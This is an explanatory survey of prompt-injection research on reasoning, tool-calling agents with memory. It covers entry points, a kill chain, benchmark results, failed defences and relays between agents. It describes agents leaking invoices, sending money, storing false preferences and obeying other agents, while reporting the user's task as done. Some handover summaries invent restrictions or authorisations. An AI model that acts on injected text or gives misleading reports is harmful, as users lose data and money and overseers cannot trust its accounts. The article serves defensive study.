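# Prompt injection in AI systems that reason, call tools and keep memory before acting

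## What is prompt injection, and what is an agent that reasons before acting?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Someone with no authority over the system writes text that the model reads while working and treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reasoning, calling tools and reading the results until its task is done. A successful attack on a chatbot usually spoils an answer, but the same attack on an agent can make it send an email, transfer money or save a false note that it will read again later.

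*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, gives a simple example. An assistant reads its user's email and finds a message from an attacker, which states that the user likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. The user never expressed this preference. An assistant that believes the message leaks an invoice, and one that also saves the claim in its notes about the user may leak every later invoice.

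### One sequence of tokens

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses a comparison with SQL injection to explain why a language model may follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. In SQL injection, a database attack nearly thirty years old, someone types database commands into a form on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can permanently fix this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately so that it is never interpreted as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes both the recruiter's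 request and the candidate's line as text to continue from.

An agent's context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output. Usually, the developer writes a system prompt with standing instructions, the user writes a request, and tools return results such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a formatting step joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. The model's architecture does not keep the parts separate, so an email from a stranger passes through the same computation as the user's request.

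The markers have an effect because developers train models to respect them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, from the company's own rules down through developers to users. Tool results and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to that text. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow such a ranking, uses the order system, developer, user, tool. Under either ranking, the model should treat the invoice email only as text to summarise. The ranking is a goal of training, however, and models may not always follow it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's production models do not yet fully match the document, partly because no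 training process covers every situation and partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

There is some direct evidence that models learn the boundary at least partly through training, and that they apply it imperfectly. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have had only general training on text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. In every pair, tuning strengthened the model's preference for genuine markers over the same characters encoded as ordinary text.

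In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. They then tested it on text that sounded like a user but was inside tool markers. The classifier mostly labelled it as user text and gave the correct label, tool output, a probability of only 9 to 20 percent, depending on the model. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The model seems to rely more on how a text sounds, which the attacker controls, than on where it came from.

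It is less settled whether prompt injection can be fixed. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, where a deputy is a privileged program that acts on other people's requests. Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to models failing to perceive correctly where text comes from, which seems more like something better training could repair. They also think that current models resist mostly by memorising known attacks, so that repair, if it is possible, has hardly begun.

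### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, document or email for the model to fetch.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed, on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, that once an application retrieves outside content, anyone who can write that content can give the model instructions. It also describes many of the attacks that worry people about agents today, including injections that email assistants pass from inbox to inbox and injections that copy themselves into a system's memory.

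Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". A jailbreaker, typically the user, wants the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may want an ordinary action that no safety rule forbids, such as forwarding an invoice. A model can therefore be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still have no reason to refuse this one.

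Definitions of prompt injection differ in borderline cases. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, while the definition in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. The invoice email is indirect injection under both definitions.

The invoice email is also typical of how the attack has changed. Early injections could be as crude as a command, pasted into a Wikipedia article, to any AI system that read it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections in real use increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people by appearing legitimate. The invoice email can make a false claim about the user without giving any instruction, so a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the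 context to do so.

### One cycle of an agent

The simplest chatbot answers a question and stops. Any error appears in the answer, where a person may notice it. An agent uses the same kind of model inside a program that carries out the model's requests and feeds the results back to it.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop down compactly. At step t the context is

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁),

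where T is the user's task, each A is an earlier action of the agent and each O is what the tools returned. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of it:

Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ).

The program executes any tool calls in Aₜ, appends the results to the history, and begins the next step. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call. Once the attacker's text is in some O, it is in the same history as the user's task T and stays there, so an email that the agent opened at step 2 can still influence what it does at step 9.

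Suppose the user asks the assistant to send this month's invoice to a client and deal with any replies. The agent reads the request and may then write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is text a model produces for itself before it answers or acts. Users often never see this text. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that reasoning models write hundreds of tokens between reading an injection and acting. The model then makes a tool call, which Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define as the structured output in which the model selects a tool and supplies values for its arguments. Here, it selects a mail tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and an attachment. The surrounding program, not the model, sends the email and returns a result, which the model reads before it decides on another step. Some agents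 also have memory. In the set-up of Yang and colleagues, the memory system fetches stored items that look relevant before each session and puts them in front of the request. After the session, it processes a record of what happened and stores the outcome.

Now let the stranger's email be among the replies.

- Reading: the mail tool returns the message, and the false preference enters the context. Email is only one of many ways in.
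- Reasoning: the model may remark that the claim comes from a stranger. Or it may list "invoices also go to this address" among the requirements of the task, and from then on the claim stands in the model's own words.
- Tool call: the agent may make an extra call to forward the invoice, or it may add a second recipient to the call the user did ask for. A check on which tools the agent uses would miss the added recipient.
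- Reading the result: the mail tool confirms that the message went out. This looks like success, and the agent may report the job done.
- Memory: the system may condense the session into a note that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded, with no trace of who said so. A later session can then begin with that note already in the context.
- Handover: if the agent passes its results to another agent, the claim may arrive there as part of a colleague's summary.

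One of these failures doesn't always lead to the next, and a later one can happen even if the agent avoided an earlier one. In MemoryDojo, the record sent to memory includes tool results whether or not the agent acted on them, so an agent might decline to forward anything today and still end up with the false preference in memory.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model is the set of assumptions that security researchers make in advance about what an attacker can do. In the fairly standard threat model for indirect injection, the attacker can write some of the content the agent will read but cannot change the model, the system prompt or the user's request. Yang and colleagues use a narrow version, in which the attacker adds text to one tool result, once, and takes no part in later tasks.

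Studies differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. He and colleagues describe a realistic attacker, who knows neither the system's design nor the user's task and cannot watch the agent work, and an adaptive one, who knows all of this and revises the injected text after each failure. Hofer and colleagues assume full knowledge of the system's design, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. The sender of the invoice email could manage with only an address to write to and a guess that an assistant reads the inbox.

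A prompt injection attack needs two things, which OpenAI's security engineers call a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the system, such as text the agent will read, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, an assistant that can read mail but cannot send anything cannot forward an invoice, even if an email tricks it into trying.

The threat model is less clear when users delegate authority themselves. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit, and a stranger adds an item, He and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection, because the user authorised the list. A request to "take whatever action is needed" on the day's email falls somewhere between that case and a clear injection. OpenAI advises against such broad requests because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead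 the model. They also make it harder to tell afterwards whether the agent departed from the user's wishes.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves his aim. Much of the research behind such figures uses AgentDojo, a simulated environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built so that agents could work with realistic tools and made-up data. It has four suites of tasks. In each one, every user task meets every injection task, which is the attacker's goal, and each pairing makes one security case. At release the numbers were these:

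| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test case, the framework places the attack text where an outsider's words could plausibly appear, such as the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task, and its tool calls change the simulated accounts. At the end, program code inspects those accounts to check, for example, whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They also record how often the agent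 completes the user's task, with and without an attack, because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score.

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to Hofer and colleagues, and is still heavily used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo suites, and MemoryDojo links AgentDojo tasks into sequences of sessions that share a memory.

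Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same tasks, because they depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues scored one set of banking runs by two rules. AgentDojo's rule, which requires the attack to achieve the attacker's full goal, gave a success rate of 34 percent. The researchers' looser rule, which counts any harmful action carrying the attacker's details, gave 48 percent. The extra cases were partial successes, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. The standard rate also covers only the session in which the attack arrives. An agent that ignores the invoice email on Monday but begins forwarding invoices on Thursday would count as having resisted, so Yang and colleagues measure later sessions separately.

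A low attack success rate can mislead for other reasons. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that weak models sometimes looked safe because they failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. The rate also always depends on both the model and the attack. It is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but fails against the next, so they designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks. An agent that scores near zero against the attack text supplied with the benchmark may still fail against someone who keeps rewriting the email.

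## Where can hostile text enter the pipeline, and how far does it travel?

The invoice email arrived through the inbox, but an agent also reads from many other places, and strangers can write to more of them than its user may realise. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), lists the entry points, what an attacker needs beforehand, and how long a compromise lasts. The table below adapts that list, with a separate row for tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to the model.

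| What enters | What the attacker must control | What a success changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The chat box, or text that the user pastes into it | The agent's answers, and any action open to that user | Usually one session |
| Retrieved documents and web pages | A web page, or a document in a collection the system searches | Answers and actions whenever a search brings up the text | As long as the text stays online or in the search index |
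| Tool descriptions | A tool that the user installs, or an update to one | Which tools the agent picks and how it uses them | As long as the tool stays installed |
| Tool results | A record or message that an honest tool returns, or the service behind the tool | The agent's next tool calls | One session, though altered files and accounts stay altered |
| Stored memories | Text that the agent will save, or the memory store itself | Later sessions, including ones about other tasks | Until someone deletes the entry |
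| Messages from other agents | One agent in the group, or something that it reads | What the receiving agent does and what it passes on | As long as agents keep passing it on |

The rows overlap because a web page usually reaches the model as a tool result, and a stored memory may have begun as a web page. The useful differences are who can write to each place and when the model reads the text. Anyone can publish a page or send an email. Getting text into a tool description is harder because the attacker must publish a tool that people install or tamper with one they already have, but the model then reads that text before it has chosen any tool. Memory looks like the hardest place to reach because outsiders can't normally write to it, but the agent may save their text there itself.

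Coding agents have further openings. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and got attacks to work through all six openings they distinguished: tool descriptions, tool results, memory, existing files, new files that the attacker adds, and skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task.

### The same text in different places

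How well a model resists an injection depends partly on where the text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* puts identical attack text in either a tool's result or the same tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal 8.8 percent of the time when the text was in the result and 74.6 percent when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9 percent for the result and 6.8 percent for the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was, so a company that tests only one location could easily choose the wrong model.

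For most models, however, testing only tool results did not miss a large weakness. It understated the higher of a model's two rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4, and two models (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) accounted for most of the average. The place where a model was weaker was also fairly stable. In 76.9 percent of cases, the place where it did worse on three of AgentDojo's task suites was also where it did worse on the fourth.

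For *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 30 long tasks in which an agent works through many files, messages and applications, and they moved the same injections among 36 kinds of location. An agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed an injection 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. This seems hard to avoid entirely, because people write README files to instruct whoever works on a project next, and an agent that ignored them would be a poor assistant.

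The most effective place to inject text varied from agent to agent, and even advanced models could not reliably pick it when Guo and colleagues had them play the attacker. When an injection failed, the agent had usually ignored it without explicitly rejecting it. The user would often get no warning of the attempt, and the same text might work the next time in a different file.

### The promptware kill chain

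Many attacks continue after hostile text reaches the model. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and that the term "prompt injection" no longer describes most of what it does. In computer security, a kill chain is the series of steps an intruder takes, each of which gives a defender a chance to interrupt the attack. Theirs has seven stages, and they applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below counts the entries in their table of cases.

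| Kill-chain stage | What the attack does | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets hostile text into the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Overcomes training or instructions that would stop the model | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out what data and tools are in reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Leaves text that keeps coming back | 17 |
| Command and control | Makes the system keep fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
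| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Does the intended harm, such as leaking data | 36 |

Attacks can skip stages or combine them. With the invoice email, initial access happens when the mail tool returns the message. The attacker may not need privilege escalation, because the model would forward an invoice anyway. If the email stays in the inbox, a later search may bring it back, which Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent persistence. If the assistant saves the false preference in notes that the system loads every time, it comes back no matter what the user asks about, which they call retrieval-independent persistence. Lateral movement would begin when the assistant passed the false preference to another agent.

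In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm called Morris II that arrived in an email, stayed in the victim's email database and made the assistant copy it into outgoing messages. In October 2024, another demonstration planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it check a web page for new commands, so the attacker could change them later without another injection.

Brodt and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many attacks went through four or more stages. The abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen", but the paper's tables list 22, of which 13 reached four stages, nine reached five and none reached six. The introduction's figure probably covers only the cases from 2025 and January 2026, since the tables list fifteen for that period.

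A four-stage attack may also sound more extensive than it is. Nearly every case counts as having initial access, privilege escalation and an action on objective, so an attack needs only one more stage to reach four. That stage was persistence in nine of the 13 four-stage attacks and lateral movement in the other four.

The share of long attacks rose from none of three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. But Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and over the same years products gained the memory and tools that the later stages require. The count is good evidence that long attacks are possible against real products, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

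Multi-step attacks also work on more recent agents. Liu and colleagues recorded Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) doing ordinary tasks, had other models design attacks for each recording, and reran the tasks with the hostile text inserted. Of the 479 attacks they confirmed, 62 took two steps, 237 took three and 180 took four or more, passing through files, memory and sub-agents. They kept only attacks that succeeded in at least two steps, so these figures don't measure the success rate either.

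### Measuring survival at each stage

A defender would like to know how often hostile text gets through and where it stops. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured both by putting a unique random code, called a canary, into each attack text and logging every place where the code turned up. An attack could pass through four stages:

- Exposed: the code appears in a tool result that the agent reads.
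- Persisted: the agent writes the code to memory.
- Relayed: a second agent reads it from memory.
- Executed: the code appears in an outgoing tool call, such as a report emailed to the attacker.

In each of the study's 950 runs, a model had to summarise some material and email the result. The five models tested were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the runs, 764 used ordinary text: 428 attacks without a defence, 80 attacks with one and 256 clean runs for comparison. The other 186 tested further formats, mainly PDF files.

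In the two-agent relay, agent A reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and agent B reads the summary and sends a report. An attack has to survive every stage, so its overall chance of success is a product:

P(executed) = P(exposed) × P(persisted | exposed) × P(relayed | persisted) × P(executed | relayed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the chance that the code reaches memory once the agent has seen it. The results of the relay, without defences, work out as follows:

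| Model (as both agents) | Runs | Exposed | Persisted, given exposed | Relayed, given persisted | Executed, given relayed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | no data | no data | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 1 | 0 | no data | no data | 0 |

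For GPT-5-mini, the calculation is 1 × 0.15 × 1 × 1 = 0.15. It blocked attacks only when agent A wrote the summary, and no later stage stopped the three that got through. Three attacks are too few to conclude that the later stages never stop anything, and the 15 percent rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 36 percent. The two Claude models let nothing into memory in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. Because nothing got through, these runs can't show what a Claude agent would do after reading a poisoned summary.

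When the attack was visible text in a PDF, its overall success rate was zero against both GPT-4o-mini and Claude, but for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini's product was 1 × 1 × 1 × 0, meaning the hostile text reached memory and the second agent every time and only the last step failed. When DeepSeek wrote the memory entry and GPT-4o-mini read it, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attack in all three runs. Wang suggests this happened because DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased it into something less like a command. If so, the factors in the equation depend on which models are combined, and a developer can't measure each model separately and multiply the results.

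Whether a model acts on an injected instruction also depends on what the user asks. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 model endpoints and found that a model can store an injected instruction without acting on it. GPT-5.4 leaked nothing in 40 runs when the user asked only for a draft email, but in a follow-up where the user asked it to send one, it leaked the document in all 20 runs.

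The canary method can also misclassify runs. It counts a refusal that quotes the code in an outgoing message as a successful attack. Wang found no such mistakes in a manual check of 22 compromised runs, but the results by scenario include 49 compromised runs. It seems more worrying that the method would count a summary as clean if it reworded the attacker's request and dropped the code. The false preference in the invoice email could survive this way.

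### Zero of 24 and eight of eight

Outside the relay, Wang tried three other kinds of attack with ordinary text. In one, the hostile text was in memory before the session began, and in another, it arrived in a tool result. The third told the agent to raise its own access rights first, and it almost never worked on any model, probably because the request was obviously hostile.

DeepSeek resisted all 24 attacks through poisoned memory but fell for all eight through poisoned tool results and all eight in the relay. Its average of 25 percent across the four kinds of attack doesn't describe its behaviour on any of these three. GPT-4o-mini's average of 53 percent is similarly misleading. The model failed every time on three kinds of attack and never on the fourth, so a different mix of tests could have produced almost any average.

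Wang explains the difference by saying that DeepSeek treats live tool results as more reliable than stored records. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the relay, where the second agent also read the hostile text from memory. In the PDF version, DeepSeek as the second agent followed that text in all nine undefended runs. Something else about the stored record, perhaps its wording or the text around it, may explain the difference. The tests that put identical text in tool results and tool descriptions are better evidence that location matters, but they did not cover memory.

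Neither Claude model carried out an attack in 164 undefended runs with ordinary text. Wang attributes this to the step where Claude writes a summary to memory, but only 40 of those runs were relay runs with such a step. In the others, Claude seems to have read the hostile text and not acted on it, which is good behaviour but not evidence about summaries.

The models tested were also mostly small or cheap, and newer versions have since replaced them. The attacks were undisguised commands that nobody adjusted after a failure, so Claude's zero applies only to easy attacks.

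### Defences that guarded the wrong channel

Wang tested three simple defences separately and then together. A write filter scanned what the agent saved to memory for suspicious keywords. A detector used a second model to check the agent's outgoing tool queries. Spotlighting put markers around outside text to show the model that it was data. The attack still succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek under all four conditions, both in the relay and through poisoned tool results. Spotlighting also cut GPT-4o-mini's success at the user's own task from 63 to 50 percent.

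According to Wang, each defence monitored a channel that the attack did not use. The clearest case is the detector, which checked what the agent sent out, but the attack was in what the agent received. The detector made no difference in the PDF tests either, where DeepSeek still carried out every attack. The write filter missed hostile text that was in memory before the session started, because the agent never wrote that text and so the filter never checked it.

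This explanation doesn't account for every result. In the relay, the hostile text passed through the write filter on its way to memory, and the filter didn't stop it. In the PDF relay, the same filter stopped all six attacks on DeepSeek. Perhaps its keywords matched the wording of the PDF attack but not the other. Wang also says in one place that spotlighting wraps tool results and in another that it misses them. If it did wrap them, it covered the right channel but was too weak.

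*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* gives better support for the general point. In its tests, prompt-based defences, including spotlighting, substantially reduced attacks through tool results but left much more risk from attacks through tool descriptions. A filter that took the descriptions into account reduced attacks through both. Wang's defences were also lightweight imitations of published ones, so their failure is only weak evidence against the originals.

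### Runs that complete both tasks

In a typical compromised run, GPT-4o-mini read the poisoned memory at step 1, emailed a proper report to the user's supervisor at step 2 and emailed another report to the attacker at step 3. An agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's, in either order. This helps the attacker, because a user who gets a good report has little reason to look further, and a test that checks only whether the report arrived would count the run as a success.

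Such a run is difficult to spot before the harm occurs. Wang measured how much each step's vocabulary differed from the user's request and found almost no difference between clean and attacked runs until the harmful email. Timing doesn't help much either. GPT-4o-mini usually acted on the injection at the very next step, but DeepSeek sometimes acted on it as many as 12 steps later, after finishing the user's whole task. Counting report emails helps somewhat in this set-up, since compromised GPT-4o-mini runs averaged 1.26 and clean ones 0.57.

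Liu and colleagues describe an attack that counting would not have caught. An agent was asked to reconcile a shop's refunds. In the clean run, it paid two refunds and noted that a third order had already been refunded. In the attacked run, the response to the first payment included a false note that the third order's refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against the shop's real records, and they all matched. It then refunded that customer a second time, paying $3,612.59, and reported the payment as a correction.

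Here the attacker's action looked like careful work on the user's task. The agent checked the details of the refund but not the claim that the refund had failed. In 387 of the 479 attacks that Liu and colleagues studied, the agent still completed the work the user had asked for. The other 92 attacks changed that work or cut it short. The study excluded runs in which the agent abandoned the task, which partly explains the high share of completed tasks.

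### Handover between agents

When one agent passes work to another, a stranger's text can arrive as a colleague's. Wang tested this by pairing different models in the PDF relay, with three attacked runs for each pair:

| Agent A (writes to memory) | Agent B (reads and sends) | Reached memory | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
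| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude Haiku blocked the attack as the writer but carried it out in two of three runs as the reader. Wang concludes that the model's defence works only when it writes, and recommends putting a resistant model wherever agents write to shared memory. The advice is easy to follow and may well be good, but the evidence for the conclusion is thin, since the confidence interval for two out of three runs goes from 21 to 94 percent. The conclusion also conflicts with another of Wang's results, in which the hostile text was in memory from the start and Claude Haiku read it and resisted in all 20 runs. If the difference is real, it may come from the form of the text, because a summary by another agent looks more like a legitimate part of the job than a stray command in a record.

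Other studies also suggest that agents trust each other too much. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it. Some of them had refused the same command when it came from a user or a retrieved document. The calling agent only had to pass the command on. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. A difference in method helps explain the gap between 31 and 100 percent. The 2026 attacks included instructions hidden in a compromised agent's output, while in the 2025 study one agent directly asked another to run the command.

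A direct request from one agent to another is hard to defend against because agents in a group are supposed to act on each other's requests. A helper agent would be useless if it refused the user's instructions when a coordinating agent passed them on. But if an injection has influenced the coordinator, the coordinator's request gives the injected text an authority it didn't have before. The helper sees only the request and may have no way to tell which parts came from the user.

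Handovers can also create false instructions when there is no attacker. Agents that run out of context on long jobs write a summary from which the work continues. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that 1.2 to 2.4 percent of such summaries contained a restriction that nobody had given, and 0.1 to 1.3 percent contained an invented authorisation. The true shares may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases read only summaries flagged by a set of rules. OpenAI has described a case from training in which an agent obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. An investigator who finds an unexplained permission in a handover therefore can't assume that an attacker put it there, and an attacker's false permission could pass for an ordinary mistake.

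## When does a reasoning agent decide to follow an injected instruction?

Logging where hostile text appears shows how far an attack got, but not when the agent became committed to obeying it. In the invoice email example, the agent might be certain to forward the invoice once the message is in its context, or the outcome might remain open while it writes its reasoning. In the first case, a detector that checks incoming text has all the information that determines the outcome, and one test run shows what the agent will do. In the second, the outcome also depends on the reasoning, so the detector can't fully predict it from the incoming text, and a second run may end differently.

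Jia and colleagues reran agents many times from the moment they read an injection to see when they decided whether to follow it. Their main agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small, downloadable model whose written reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning off, the outcome was nearly settled once the agent had read the injection, but with it on, over a third of the variation in outcomes was still undetermined at that point.

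### Rerunning an agent from the moment it reads the injection

In each recorded AgentDojo episode, the researchers found the first step at which the agent's context contained the injected tool result. They replayed the tool calls up to that step to restore the simulated accounts, and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the logged one byte for byte. The agent then ran freely to the end of the episode. It did this eight times per situation without reasoning and four times with it, and the researchers analysed 18,091 runs in all.

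Runs from the same situation are identical until the agent reads the injection, so any difference between them must arise afterwards. Because the method needs no access to a model's internals, it also works on commercial models available only through an API.

The study is limited by its starting situations, which came from episodes that Qwen3-8B had produced without reasoning. Nearly all the other agents continued from that history, but a reasoning agent might have reached the hostile text by a different route or never opened it. The study also used only one benchmark, AgentDojo.

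An agent that doesn't reason may leave no gap between reading an injection and acting on it. In 29 percent of the banking episodes in which Qwen3-8B complied without reasoning, it acted in the same step that it read the injection. Some earlier test set-ups seemed to show a gap, because a classifier reading only part of the context could predict which episodes would go wrong. Jia and colleagues traced this to an unusual prompt layout that puts the list of tools after the newest tool result. In the standard layout, the injection ended 96 percent of the way through the context, and the classifier reached its best accuracy only at the very end. Moving the list of tools created the apparent gap and also cut the attack success rate from 48 to 29 percent, so results from that layout may not apply to ordinary agents.

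### The read-time share

Let p(s) be the share of runs from situation s in which the agent complies with the injection, and let ȳ be the average over all situations. The read-time share is

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ)).

The numerator is the variance between situations, and the denominator is the total variance of the yes-or-no outcome. V is therefore the fraction of the variance that is already fixed when the agent reads the injection.

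Two invented cases show the extremes of V. If an agent faces 100 hostile emails, always obeys 50 of them and never obeys the other 50, its average obedience rate is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between situations is also 0.25, so V = 1. If the agent instead obeys each of the 100 emails half the time, the average and total variance are the same, but the obedience rate doesn't differ between situations, so V = 0. Both agents have an attack success rate of 50 percent, but a detector that reads the email could in principle predict perfectly whether the first agent will obey, and could do no better than chance for the second.

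As an intermediate case, suppose the agent obeys half the emails 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The variance between situations is 0.4² = 0.16, which gives V = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. Jia and colleagues measured a value close to this for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, although its actual mixture of situations was different.

V limits every detector that works at reading time, because anything such a detector examines, whether the text or the model's internal activity, is identical across all runs from one situation.

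### What changes when the agent reasons

The table gives the main results. A mixed situation is one in which some runs complied and others did not.

| Agent and tasks | V without reasoning | V with reasoning | Mixed situations, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four suites | 0.91 | 0.62 | 7% → 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.91 | 0.66 | 7% → 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 0.79 | 0.47 | 13% → 40% |
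| Qwen3-8B, workspace | 0.88 | 0.46 | 2% → 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 0.90 | 0.35 | 9% → 59% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 4% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 9% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 | 42% → 35% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 29% → 29% |

For Qwen3-8B, the drop in V from 0.91 to 0.62 is well outside the margin of error (the 95 percent interval for the drop is 0.22 to 0.38), and V fell significantly in every suite. The combined 0.62 probably understates how often the outcome is still undecided within a single kind of work, because it counts differences between suites as variance between situations. With reasoning, attacks succeeded 6 percent of the time in the workspace suite and 67 percent in the Slack suite. Three of the four suites have a V below 0.5 on their own.

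Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode lowered V on the banking tasks by 0.24, with the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words held equal. These settings normally differ between the two modes, but they do not explain the change, since giving the non-reasoning mode the reasoning mode's settings moved V by only 0.01.

Results for the other models are less clear. Qwen3-14B's drop is statistically significant under AgentDojo's own rule for a successful attack but not under the researchers' looser one, and Gemini's combined drop is not significant under either. Even without reasoning, Nemotron's and Gemini's decisions were only partly settled at reading time. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for the Qwen3 models but raised it for Nemotron and Gemini, so extra time to reason does not always make a model more careful.

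A low V also doesn't show that an agent deliberates. The agent may decide late, or behave erratically and hardly decide at all. SmolLM3-3B seems erratic. In one run it wrote that the injected request had nothing to do with its task, then transferred money to the attacker in its next call.

V measures little in a model that almost always resists. DeepSeek-v4-flash complied in only one of 120 runs, and the researchers excluded it from their claims. The agents with informative results are mostly small, and it is not yet known whether the strongest current models show the same pattern under attacks that sometimes succeed against them.

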